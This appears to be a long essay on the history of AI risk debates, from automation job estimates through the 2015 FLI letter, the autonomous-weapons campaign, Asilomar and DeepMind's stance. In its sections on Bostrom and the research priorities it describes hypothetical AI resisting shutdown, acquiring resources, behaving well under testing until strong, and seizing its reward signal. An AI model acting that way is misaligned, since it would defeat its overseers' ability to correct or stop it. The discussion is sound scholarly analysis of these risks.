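The best-known reply came from three economists in Germany, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Using an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores for the American workers varied with these tasks and with characteristics such as education and income. They then used that relationship to predict a score for each person's job. They found that 9 per cent of American jobs had a score of at least 70 per cent. The average across 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

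A simplified example shows why it matters whether one counts occupations or individual jobs. Suppose three occupations have 100 workers each, and a machine can replace anyone whose job involves neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues report that 24 per cent of bookkeeping clerks and 4 per cent of shop assistants have such jobs. The figure for the third occupation, 30 per cent of delivery drivers, is invented for this example.

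| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | At risk, counting occupations | At risk, counting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 100 | 24 |
| Shop assistants | 92% | 100 | 4 |
| Delivery drivers | 69% | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | 200 of 300 (67%) | 58 of 300 (19%) |

Counting by occupation classes every clerk as at risk, including the 76 who deal with people, but no drivers. Counting by job can therefore raise the figure for some occupations, but here it greatly lowers the total.

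Arntz and colleagues warned that even their 9 per cent was not a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers can move to other tasks, and cheaper production can raise demand and create jobs. They cited an estimate that computerisation created 11.6 million more jobs than it destroyed in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. In public debate, people still largely read the 9 per cent as a forecast, as they had the 47 per cent. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) presented the lower figure with the answer "Well, probably not". In December 2016 a White House report on AI and the economy combined the two into a range of 9 to 47 per cent of jobs threatened in the next decade or so, which is too wide to be much use in planning a retraining budget.

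Frey and Osborne replied that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income in their model, which implied that a female taxi driver with a doctorate is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' work varies enough to explain such a large gap. Even where work does vary, firms can reorganise it to suit the machine. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters. Nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp post, so a count of automatable tasks would have rated the job safe, but electric lighting abolished it.

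Coelli and Borland, critics of Frey and Osborne, also doubt that differences between colleagues explain the 9 per cent. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups. Suppose one group contains two occupations of equal size, with scores of 95 and 5 per cent, and the survey's questions don't distinguish between them. Everyone in the group then gets a prediction of about 50 per cent, and the share above the cut-off falls from half to zero, even if everyone in each occupation does identical work.

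This objection seems the most damaging to the 9 per cent estimate, and a later OECD study supports it. That study left out the personal characteristics and found 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, with another 32 per cent at a risk of between 50 and 70 per cent. A cut-off of 50 per cent would have raised its estimate to 46 per cent. Arntz and colleagues were right that treating every clerk alike exaggerates the risk, but their data were too coarse to show by how much. Their figure is also not independent evidence about what machines can do, since it rests on the scores derived from the same 70 labels.

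### Checking the labels

In early 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked much larger groups which of those 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

| Who judged the 70 occupations | People | Average number at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 |
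| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 |
| Frey and Osborne's workshop | A small group | 37 |

The workshop's total matched that of the non-experts, but specialists in both fields gave lower totals, even though Walsh's question was looser. The workshop had asked about state-of-the-art equipment, while Walsh allowed twenty more years of progress. If the 47 per cent estimate fell in proportion to the specialists' lower totals, it would be between 37 and 40 per cent, though the model's output would not change in simple proportion. The non-experts were readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. The article also discussed Frey and Osborne's study, whose conclusions may have influenced their answers.

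Walsh compared totals, which don't show whether the right occupations got the label. Coelli and Borland examined individual occupations and singled out accountants and auditors. The official description of these jobs includes interpreting records to give advice, and some of the tasks involve interviewing staff, so it is hard to see why the workshop thought machines of 2013 could do all of the work. Coelli and Borland also objected to the assumption that enough data would be available, because collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

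### Employment since 2013

Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7 per cent and the others by about 11 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Employment of personal care aides, with a score of 74 per cent, nearly doubled to more than 2 million. The individual scores predicted slow growth better than the high-risk category did. But they added nothing to the prediction once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation was routine, the distinction that Frey and Osborne had thought inadequate.

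This shows that the scores were a poor guide for deciding which workers would need help first. It doesn't refute the claim that automating the jobs was feasible, and five years is a short time to test for a change that might take twenty.

Chatbots that could write and program arrived after that test. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported from payroll records that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The effect does not seem to have spread to the whole economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, the head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market in July 2026. Both findings can be true, because young people in a few occupations are a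 small part of the workforce. Anthropic sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about McCrory's conclusion, but it contradicted his chief executive's warnings.

The effect may be on pay instead. Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth*, describes research suggesting that AI is slowing wage growth without necessarily taking jobs. Frey and Osborne expected something like this in 2023, when they compared generative AI, which produces text and images, to satellite navigation, which let people who didn't know a city's streets compete with its taxi drivers. When Uber entered an American city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent, but the number of jobs didn't. The Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, also predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not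 the jobs themselves. Arntz and colleagues made a similar argument ten years earlier.

Frey and Osborne have changed their minds about some of the obstacles to automation. In 2013 travel agents scored only 10 per cent, but ten years later Frey and Osborne expected their jobs to disappear, along with those of telemarketers and call centre operators, because AI could now handle many remote conversations. They still thought physical work in unpredictable places was fairly safe, since a mistake in traffic can kill someone. They also thought AI could recombine ideas but not make conceptual leaps, and that larger models alone would not greatly extend what machines could automate. The mathematical results of 2026 make their view of creativity look much too confident, at least for proving theorems. Mathematicians had scored 4.7 per cent largely because their work requires originality.

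Frey has since become more doubtful about AI's economic effects. In a 2026 article for Social Europe, he argues that AI will raise productivity less than the computer revolution did, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. He made a similar case in a November interview with Partridge (2026), *Carl Benedikt Frey*, about why new technology does not necessarily make an economy more productive. If he is right, mass replacement of workers is unlikely soon, because firms that produced as much with far fewer people would be more productive.

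## The warnings of 2014 and the open letters of 2015 to 2017

Frey and Osborne studied which jobs machines could take over. In 2014 several famous people warned the public of a larger danger, that people might lose control of the machines altogether. By January 2015 many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter about making AI safe, but the letter doesn't mention loss of control.

### Four scientists and a film

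In May 2014, while the Hollywood film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, four scientists argued in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a grave mistake. Their article, *Stephen Hawking*, takes its title from the most famous of the four, the Cambridge physicist. The others were Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

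The four wrote that no law of physics stops people from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain, so superhuman machines are possible. As Good had realised, such machines could repeatedly improve their own design. The four warned that these machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. They compared humanity's response to AI to hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and replying that we will leave the lights on.

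The physics shows only that superhuman machines are possible, not that they are likely or near. The comparison with aliens also assumes the most disputed point, because the aliens announce roughly when they will arrive. The four made a stronger case when they said that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. When so few people work on a danger, a few more can make a difference, even if nobody knows when it will arrive. Two of the four had a stake in this claim, since Tegmark had just helped to found one of the institutes they named and Hawking advised another.

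### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, contains the fullest version of the case. Its main steps are these:

1. Intelligence and goals are separate things. A machine could be extremely good at getting results and still have almost any aim, including a pointless one such as making paper clips.
2. Some subgoals help with nearly every aim. A machine that is switched off makes no paper clips, and one with more money, computers and raw materials makes more of them. A capable machine would therefore tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources, even if nobody programmed it to do either.
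3. People do not know how to write down everything they value. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into grins.
4. The step from roughly human ability to something far beyond it could be quick. The first superintelligence might then become too powerful for anyone to oppose.
5. Tests might not reveal the danger, because a machine clever enough to recognise its own weakness could behave well until it was strong.

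If all five are true, building a superintelligence would plausibly cause an existential catastrophe unless somebody first works out how to control it.

Critics have attacked each step. One common objection to the first is that engineers don't pick a machine's aims at random, so it matters little that strange aims are possible. Michael Shermer, who founded *Skeptic* magazine, objected more generally that all such scenarios need a long sequence of ifs, and that a failure at any point prevents the disaster. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes him in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptics' arguments.

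The arithmetic partly supports Shermer. If each of Bostrom's five steps has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 59 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent per step it has only a 3 per cent chance. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. But 3 per cent is still a large risk when the outcome is an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's chain is not the only way to reach one. Yampolskiy argues that dangerous AI could arise in countless ways, including someone building it on purpose, which requires no mistake about values. In a fault tree, Shermer's ifs are events joined by AND, while Yampolskiy's alternatives are branches joined by OR, which raise the total probability. However, the branches are not independent, because none of them can happen unless someone can build a machine powerful enough to do the damage.

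### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon and feeling sure you could control it. He said he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, according to domain-b's *Elon Musk funds Oxford, Cambridge research on safe and beneficial AI* (2015).

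Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015) quotes this warning alongside one from Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that machines would first take over many jobs, which should be good if managed well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people weren't worried.

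These statements brought the subject enormous attention, but they are weak evidence. None of the three men did AI research, and their assessments were not independent because they drew on the same few sources. Musk had been reading Bostrom, Gates cited Musk, and Hawking repeated Good's 1965 argument.

### Eighty people in Puerto Rico

Tegmark, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large risks from technology. The institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, according to its review of the year (Conn, 2015).

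The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the participants and the programme. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, helped to organise the conference, as did Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind. The first main session, at which Michael Osborne spoke, was about jobs. The second was about how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the third, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Vernor Vinge was on its panel, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been warning about superintelligence for more than a decade. The last session was about law and ethics.

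FLI invited no journalists and told no outsiders about the conference until it was over. Participants could not share each other's talks or remarks without permission. The organisers wanted people to speak candidly and had good reason to think reporters would make this harder. In 2009, newspapers had covered the AAAI panel before its report came out, but FLI had a text ready within a week. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot find out who argued for what, or what participants cut from the text to reach agreement.

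### A letter that nearly anyone could sign

The letter came out on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which supported the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the current count as 11,251 signatures.

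The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and would increasingly affect society. They recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter.

Much of the difference between the letter and the 2014 article is in the wording. Both contain an almost identical sentence saying that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, but the text around it is different in the letter.

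| Subject | Article, May 2014 | Letter, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible benefits | An end to war, disease and poverty | An end to disease and poverty |
| Possible harm | Creating AI might be the last event in human history | "Potential pitfalls" |
| Investment in AI | An "arms race" | A "virtuous cycle" |

People who disagreed deeply about superintelligence could sign the milder text. Its signers included Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, who would soon argue in print that superintelligence was no threat. Ben Goertzel signed too, and later published a long criticism of Bostrom. Toby Walsh explained why he signed in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* He thought AI capable of threatening society was probably another 30 or 40 years away, an estimate researchers had been giving for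 the past 30 or 40 years. He considered climate change more urgent, but wanted people to start debating weapons and jobs immediately.

Even some of those most concerned about the long term did not claim that human-level AI was close. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the director of CSER, wrote that it was at least decades away and possibly centuries. Unlike Walsh, he concluded that people would need all of that time to prepare.

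The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers thought safety work was worth doing, which was a change from 2009. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. But the signatures don't show how dangerous the signers thought AI was. Yampolskiy fairly cites this letter and others to show a broad consensus that AI risk deserves resources. He then describes people who doubt the risk from superintelligence as disputing a scientific consensus, which the letter doesn't support, because many of the doubters had signed it.

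### What the researchers proposed to study

Only the longer document that came with the letter describes any dangers. In that document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) begin with the near term. They want economists to forecast which jobs machines will take and in what order, and lawyers to work out who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They remark that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 letters of thanks.

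For computer scientists, they divide the problem of safety into four parts.

| Part | The engineer's question |
|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | Can an outsider tamper with it? |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I still fix it? |

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why the first two differ. Suppose it is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It can collect the most dirt by repeatedly dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. An engineer could prove that the robot follows its instructions perfectly, even though the floor would still be dirty.

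A proof about such a system shows that if the surroundings satisfy certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The proof is falsely reassuring if the assumptions do not hold in the real world, or if the requirements were not what people wanted. Better mathematics can't remove the second problem, because "beneficial" has no formal definition from which to start a proof.

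Russell and colleagues then apply the same four headings to AI that could surpass people at most mental tasks, repeating much of Bostrom's argument. A system pursuing almost any task would have a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. One that learns from rewards might take control of the reward signal. They recommend research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people correct them or turn them off, and on systems that learn what people value by watching what they do. They also point out that a machine that rewrites itself would need to check that its successor is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that another as powerful as itself is reliable.

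They give no probability for any of this. They argue that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building such machines was negligible, and that any chance above negligible justifies a modest investment, just as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance. They warn against confident dismissals by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

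Rutherford is a memorable but selective example. Experts have also been right to dismiss many things, and AI researchers had more often erred by expecting too much. The comparison with insurance is better, but an insurer pays when the house burns down, whereas research may turn out to be useless. The factory owner who bought sprinklers knew roughly how much they would reduce the risk, but nobody knew this about research on corrigible machines. The argument therefore justifies spending a small sum, which is all that Russell and colleagues claimed, but it would need more support to justify a large one.

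In the document, Russell and colleagues ask whether automation will widen inequality by race, class and gender, but not whether a program that makes decisions about people might discriminate. They also don't discuss competition between companies, although Russell and Tegmark had written about an arms race only months before. A firm that stops to verify its system may lose to one that doesn't, so knowing how to build a safe machine doesn't ensure that anyone will take the time to do it.

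### Ten million dollars

Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said the agreement among leading researchers had persuaded him. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). Musk's gift supplied $6 million of this. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

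The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Other sums were small. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons, according to a BBC report, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show how varied the projects were:

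- Owain Evans worked on how a machine could learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Existing methods assumed that people always act in their own best interests, so a machine using them might conclude that a procrastinator enjoys missing deadlines.
- Thomas Dietterich planned systems that could cope with situations their designers had never thought of. They would rule out unsafe actions first and choose the most useful of the rest, turning to a person when in doubt.
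- Seth Baum proposed to draw fault trees of the ways in which people might build a superintelligence, and to estimate how likely each step was.

Another grant went to AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, to investigate when AI would be able to do almost anything a person can.

These were sensible choices for a field that barely existed, but GiveWell noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because applicants had learned that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Deep learning was behind the progress that had prompted the letter, and the most capable systems of the next ten years all relied on it.

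After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but the reviewers were more reserved about the value of this work. They judged four of the projects particularly likely to help the field grow and another nine promising enough that they might have funded them directly. They had also become more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. Many three-year projects had an average budget of around $60,000 a year, which would not have paid for one graduate student. One of the reviewers, Daniel Dewey, had helped to run the competition and had written the research priorities with Russell and Tegmark, so this fairly modest assessment came partly from an insider.

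### Did journalists misread the letter?

Some news outlets presented the letter as a plan to protect humanity from machines or to rein in AI research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused these outlets of lying. It called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and said reporters had padded their stories with old quotations from Musk and Hawking instead of interviewing anyone who had worked on it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, similarly complained that few journalists had seriously examined the research priorities, which included questions about weapons and liability.

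Selman told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm such fears. He was more concerned about a mortgage company's program that might break privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and thought a few people should study whether it was feasible. He suspected fundamental barriers and doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, though by 2026 mathematicians looked like a poor example.

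The criticism of the headlines is fair, because nobody who signed the letter had agreed to rein in anything. But Popular Science had to add an update almost at once, after Musk announced his gift and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine admitted that it had probably underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Journalists had misreported the text but correctly guessed what worried some of the people behind it. The letter's mild wording won over the sceptics, but it left reporters to find the disagreement for themselves, and most of them did not look for it.

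FLI kept trying to correct the impression. Tegmark said in July that the problem with the *Terminator* films was that they distracted from the real issues. The BBC's report on the grants that week still had "evil AI" in its headline.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the comparison that became the sceptics' favourite. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. It might be a problem one day, but people had not yet landed on the planet. He also said that talk of killer robots distracted from the jobs that AI would soon affect.

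Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. Ng's version leaves out that companies were already spending heavily to develop the technology in question. Overpopulation is also slow, so a colony would notice it and have years to respond, whereas in Bostrom's fourth step there may be no time to do so. Yampolskiy adds that safety methods might take longer to develop than superintelligence, in which case a distant date is a reason to start early.

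Ng had a stronger case for doubting that early work could achieve anything. It is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will function. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of FLI's own grantees, expected superintelligent systems to be designed differently from those of 2015, and GiveWell thought the greatest risk to its grant was that the research would not help. The disagreement therefore depends less on when superintelligence arrives than on how much of the early work would apply to it.

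In his 2016 article, Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions about AI often fail to consider how it could prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that this was like accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They were right about research, since studying meltdowns doesn't deprive anyone of electricity. Etzioni's point is stronger against proposals to slow AI down, because delay can also harm people, as Horvitz had argued about hospitals. It hardly applies to the 2015 letter, which devotes far more words to the benefits of AI than to its pitfalls.

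Both camps have also questioned each other's motives. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who deny the risk to tobacco companies, because the researchers' careers and share options depend on the technology. The comparison has some merit, but safety researchers' grants depend on people being worried, and we can't judge whether the steps in Bostrom's argument are true from either side's income.

### The letter against autonomous weapons

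In January 2015, Russell and colleagues had only asked whether weapons that choose their own targets could obey the laws of war, and whether anyone could define "autonomy" precisely enough to ban them. On 28 July, FLI published an open letter that took a position on these weapons. Russell and Walsh presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and by the end of the year more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed it.

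The signatories expected the technology to be feasible within years, not decades, and feared an arms race in which any major military power that pushed ahead would force others to follow. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, the signatories argued that they would become cheap and plentiful, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists and dictators would then get them through the black market. The weapons would be well suited to assassinations and to killing members of a particular ethnic group. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines would save some soldiers' lives, but thought it would also make going to war easier. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

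This was a much stronger demand than anything in the January letter, but LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all signed. Despite their disagreements about superintelligence, researchers could agree about a weapon they already knew how to build. They clearly described how competition pushes states into building dangerous machines, although the January documents had not discussed whether it might do the same to companies.

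The roboticist Ron Arkin opposed a ban. He argued that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge, and that a machine without those emotions might one day follow the laws of war more reliably. If so, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Others objected that a ban could not work, because anyone could fit a gun and a camera to a cheap drone. Supporters replied that chemical weapons treaties have not stopped every attack either, but have kept arms manufacturers from mass-producing the weapons. That seems right about large arsenals, though inspectors can find a chemical factory more easily than software that turns a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one. It is also hard to define which weapons are "offensive", since warships already carry guns that select and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and a state can call almost any weapon defensive.

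Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons, and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. It agreed on guiding principles in 2019 but had produced no ban by the end of 2025. Most countries wanted to go further. In December 2024, 166 of them voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons, and three voted against. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The Geneva group's mandate, which ends that year, covers only the "elements of an instrument" and leaves open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

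### The Asilomar principles

FLI held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had also met. CSER (2017) calls it a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. Participants drew up a list of principles and kept only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. The final list had 23 principles, including several about risk.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
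| Safety | Systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and verifiably so where feasible |
| Failure transparency | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why |
| Capability caution | People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI |
| Risks | Efforts to reduce a risk should match its expected impact, especially if it is catastrophic or existential |
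| Self-improvement | Systems that can improve or copy themselves rapidly need strict controls |

The list fills the gap that the 2015 documents left about competition, at least in name, but it does not explain how rival companies could cooperate or who would notice if one cheated. The principle on capability departs clearly from the 2009 panel's confidence that radical outcomes were unlikely. Eight years after that panel, at least nine in ten participants agreed that nobody knew enough to call such outcomes unlikely.

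The principle on risks comes closest to risk assessment, but much was still missing. "Expected impact" is likelihood multiplied by loss, a measure that Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading for rare catastrophes. Calculating it also requires an estimate of the likelihood. A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, while a one in 10 million chance has an expected toll of 800. Someone who accepts the first estimate should spend far more on prevention than someone who accepts the second, yet both could sincerely endorse the principle.

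FLI has since stopped looking for wording that almost everyone can accept. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the letter of January 2015. Anyone can sign it, so the total is weak evidence of what AI researchers think, but its signatories have all endorsed a specific demand about superintelligence.

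## How industry figures answered by calling for debate

DeepMind's three founders had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, so they could not easily dismiss AI safety as a fantasy. But they also ran a laboratory that Google owned. When reporters asked about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, the founders had to explain why AI needed safety research but not yet a law.

### What DeepMind's founders said

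In June 2015 Mustafa Suleyman, who headed DeepMind's applied work, dismissed fears of human extinction as overblown. Three months later Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, sounded more worried in the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis*, where he called the concerns valid and wanted them "discussed and debated now", decades before AI would be powerful enough to worry about. But he also thought it "much too early to think about regulation".

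*General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay that both men wrote that year with Shane Legg, the third founder, helps to reconcile these statements (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They complained that some people thought human-level AI was just around the corner, and that doomsday images kept appearing in the media. They expected the remaining technical problems to occupy a generation of talented researchers, which would give the field time for the "subtle safety and ethical questions". Suleyman could call the alarm overblown because the danger was distant, while Hassabis could ask for an immediate debate because the answers would take a long time to find.

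Hassabis opposed early regulation of AI because he thought too little was known. He contrasted AI with embryo research, which involves a physical thing that people can decide whether they want. He said nobody knew how to build the goals of a general AI or which values to give it, so lawmakers would not know what to require. He expected research over the next decade to suggest what a regulatory framework might contain.

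This position is coherent, but it depends heavily on the estimate that human-level AI was a generation away. Legg had given a shorter estimate in a 2011 interview, where he put even odds on human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. If that date was right, the field had 13 years left in 2015, and Hassabis wanted to spend about ten of them on research before anyone drafted rules.

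Hassabis's reasoning also applies only to general AI. Police forces and banks already used narrow systems in 2015, and deciding whether a shop may scan its customers' faces doesn't require a theory of machine values. This isn't really a mistake on Hassabis's part, since he was talking about DeepMind's own work, but anyone who wanted governments to leave all AI alone could easily borrow the phrase "too early".

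He told the BBC that he worried less about people deliberately building systems to control weapons than about accidents, which he described as "something you might have missed". Horvitz and Dietterich had been trying to list what people might miss.

### Dietterich and Horvitz's five classes of risk

In 2015, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of AAAI and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. Two weeks after the open letter, they published a short statement, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, on a computing research blog. That October, they expanded it into *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) for their profession's main magazine. They wanted computer scientists to concentrate on the risks of handing high-stakes decisions to machines, and sorted those risks into five classes.

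| Class | Example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A home robot or driverless car meets a situation that its designers did not foresee | A separate process that watches the system and steps in when its behaviour departs from the design |
| Cyberattack | An attacker alters the training data, or the trade-offs written into the system | Methods that detect abnormal behaviour inside the system |
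| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A passenger asks for the airport "as quickly as possible" and the car drives at 125 mph | Systems that work out what people intend, and ask when unsure |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from the autopilot without understanding the situation | Systems that predict when a person will need to take control and brief them |
| Economic effects | Output per head grows faster than the median wage | Economic policy that spreads the gains |

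The name of the third class comes from the old story of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Dietterich and Horvitz say many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on it. They propose that a machine should consider whether most people would find a request normal or reasonable, and should always be open to feedback. This would work well for the car but would help less against the machine in Bostrom's argument, which understands that people want to correct it and has a reason to avoid correction.

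They cite China Airlines Flight 006 as an example of shared autonomy. In 1985 one engine of the Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot steered against the uneven thrust for as long as it could. The captain then switched it off without realising how much it had been compensating. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. The danger came from the handover and did not require a fault in the autopilot, so an engineer who tested only the machine would miss it.

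Researchers were already studying the first four classes, though Dietterich and Horvitz thought the effort was too small. They were more tentative about the fifth, writing that several lines of evidence suggested automation was at least partly responsible for the gap between output and wages. They did not rank the classes or estimate how likely any of them was. Their list leaves out unfair decisions and surveillance. The class on cyberattack covers criminals attacking an AI system but not criminals using one, which the 2009 panel had already worried about.

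Dietterich and Horvitz gave two answers to the fear of superintelligence. One was that the "intelligence chain reaction" that would lead to Good's intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits of algorithms, though they conceded that nobody had studied it formally in any depth. If a planning problem takes twice as long to solve for every step added to the plan, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more steps, so a machine that keeps improving itself may gain less and less. This is some reason to doubt a limitless explosion, but a weaker reason to think that machines can't far surpass people, because people face the same limits and a machine needs only to find better approximate solutions than theirs. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that self-design might produce "significant jumps" in ability.

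Their other, more original answer is that an autonomous system could be dangerous without being very intelligent if someone gave it access to dangerous resources, such as equipment that synthesises biologically active molecules, large weapons systems, or a big share of the financial markets. If so, an assessor should ask what a system can access as well as how intelligent it is. It is much easier to determine what a system can access than to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

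Although Dietterich and Horvitz judged the risk of losing control to be very small and far off, they wanted scientists to keep investigating it "via any pathway", including temporary losses of control. Their position is close to Hassabis's but depends less on a date. They also called for an "open, two-way channel" between computer scientists and the public. Listening to the public was an advance on Horvitz's 2009 panel, which had mainly considered how to reassure people. The article did not describe how the public would communicate with researchers, or what researchers would do differently if people told them to stop. Dietterich and Horvitz asked governments for research money and economic policies but did not mention regulating AI.

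### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders had already sought a firmer safeguard than debate. When Google bought the company in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that to his knowledge Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind accepted partly because of this promise. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology and give the board sole control of any general AI that DeepMind created.

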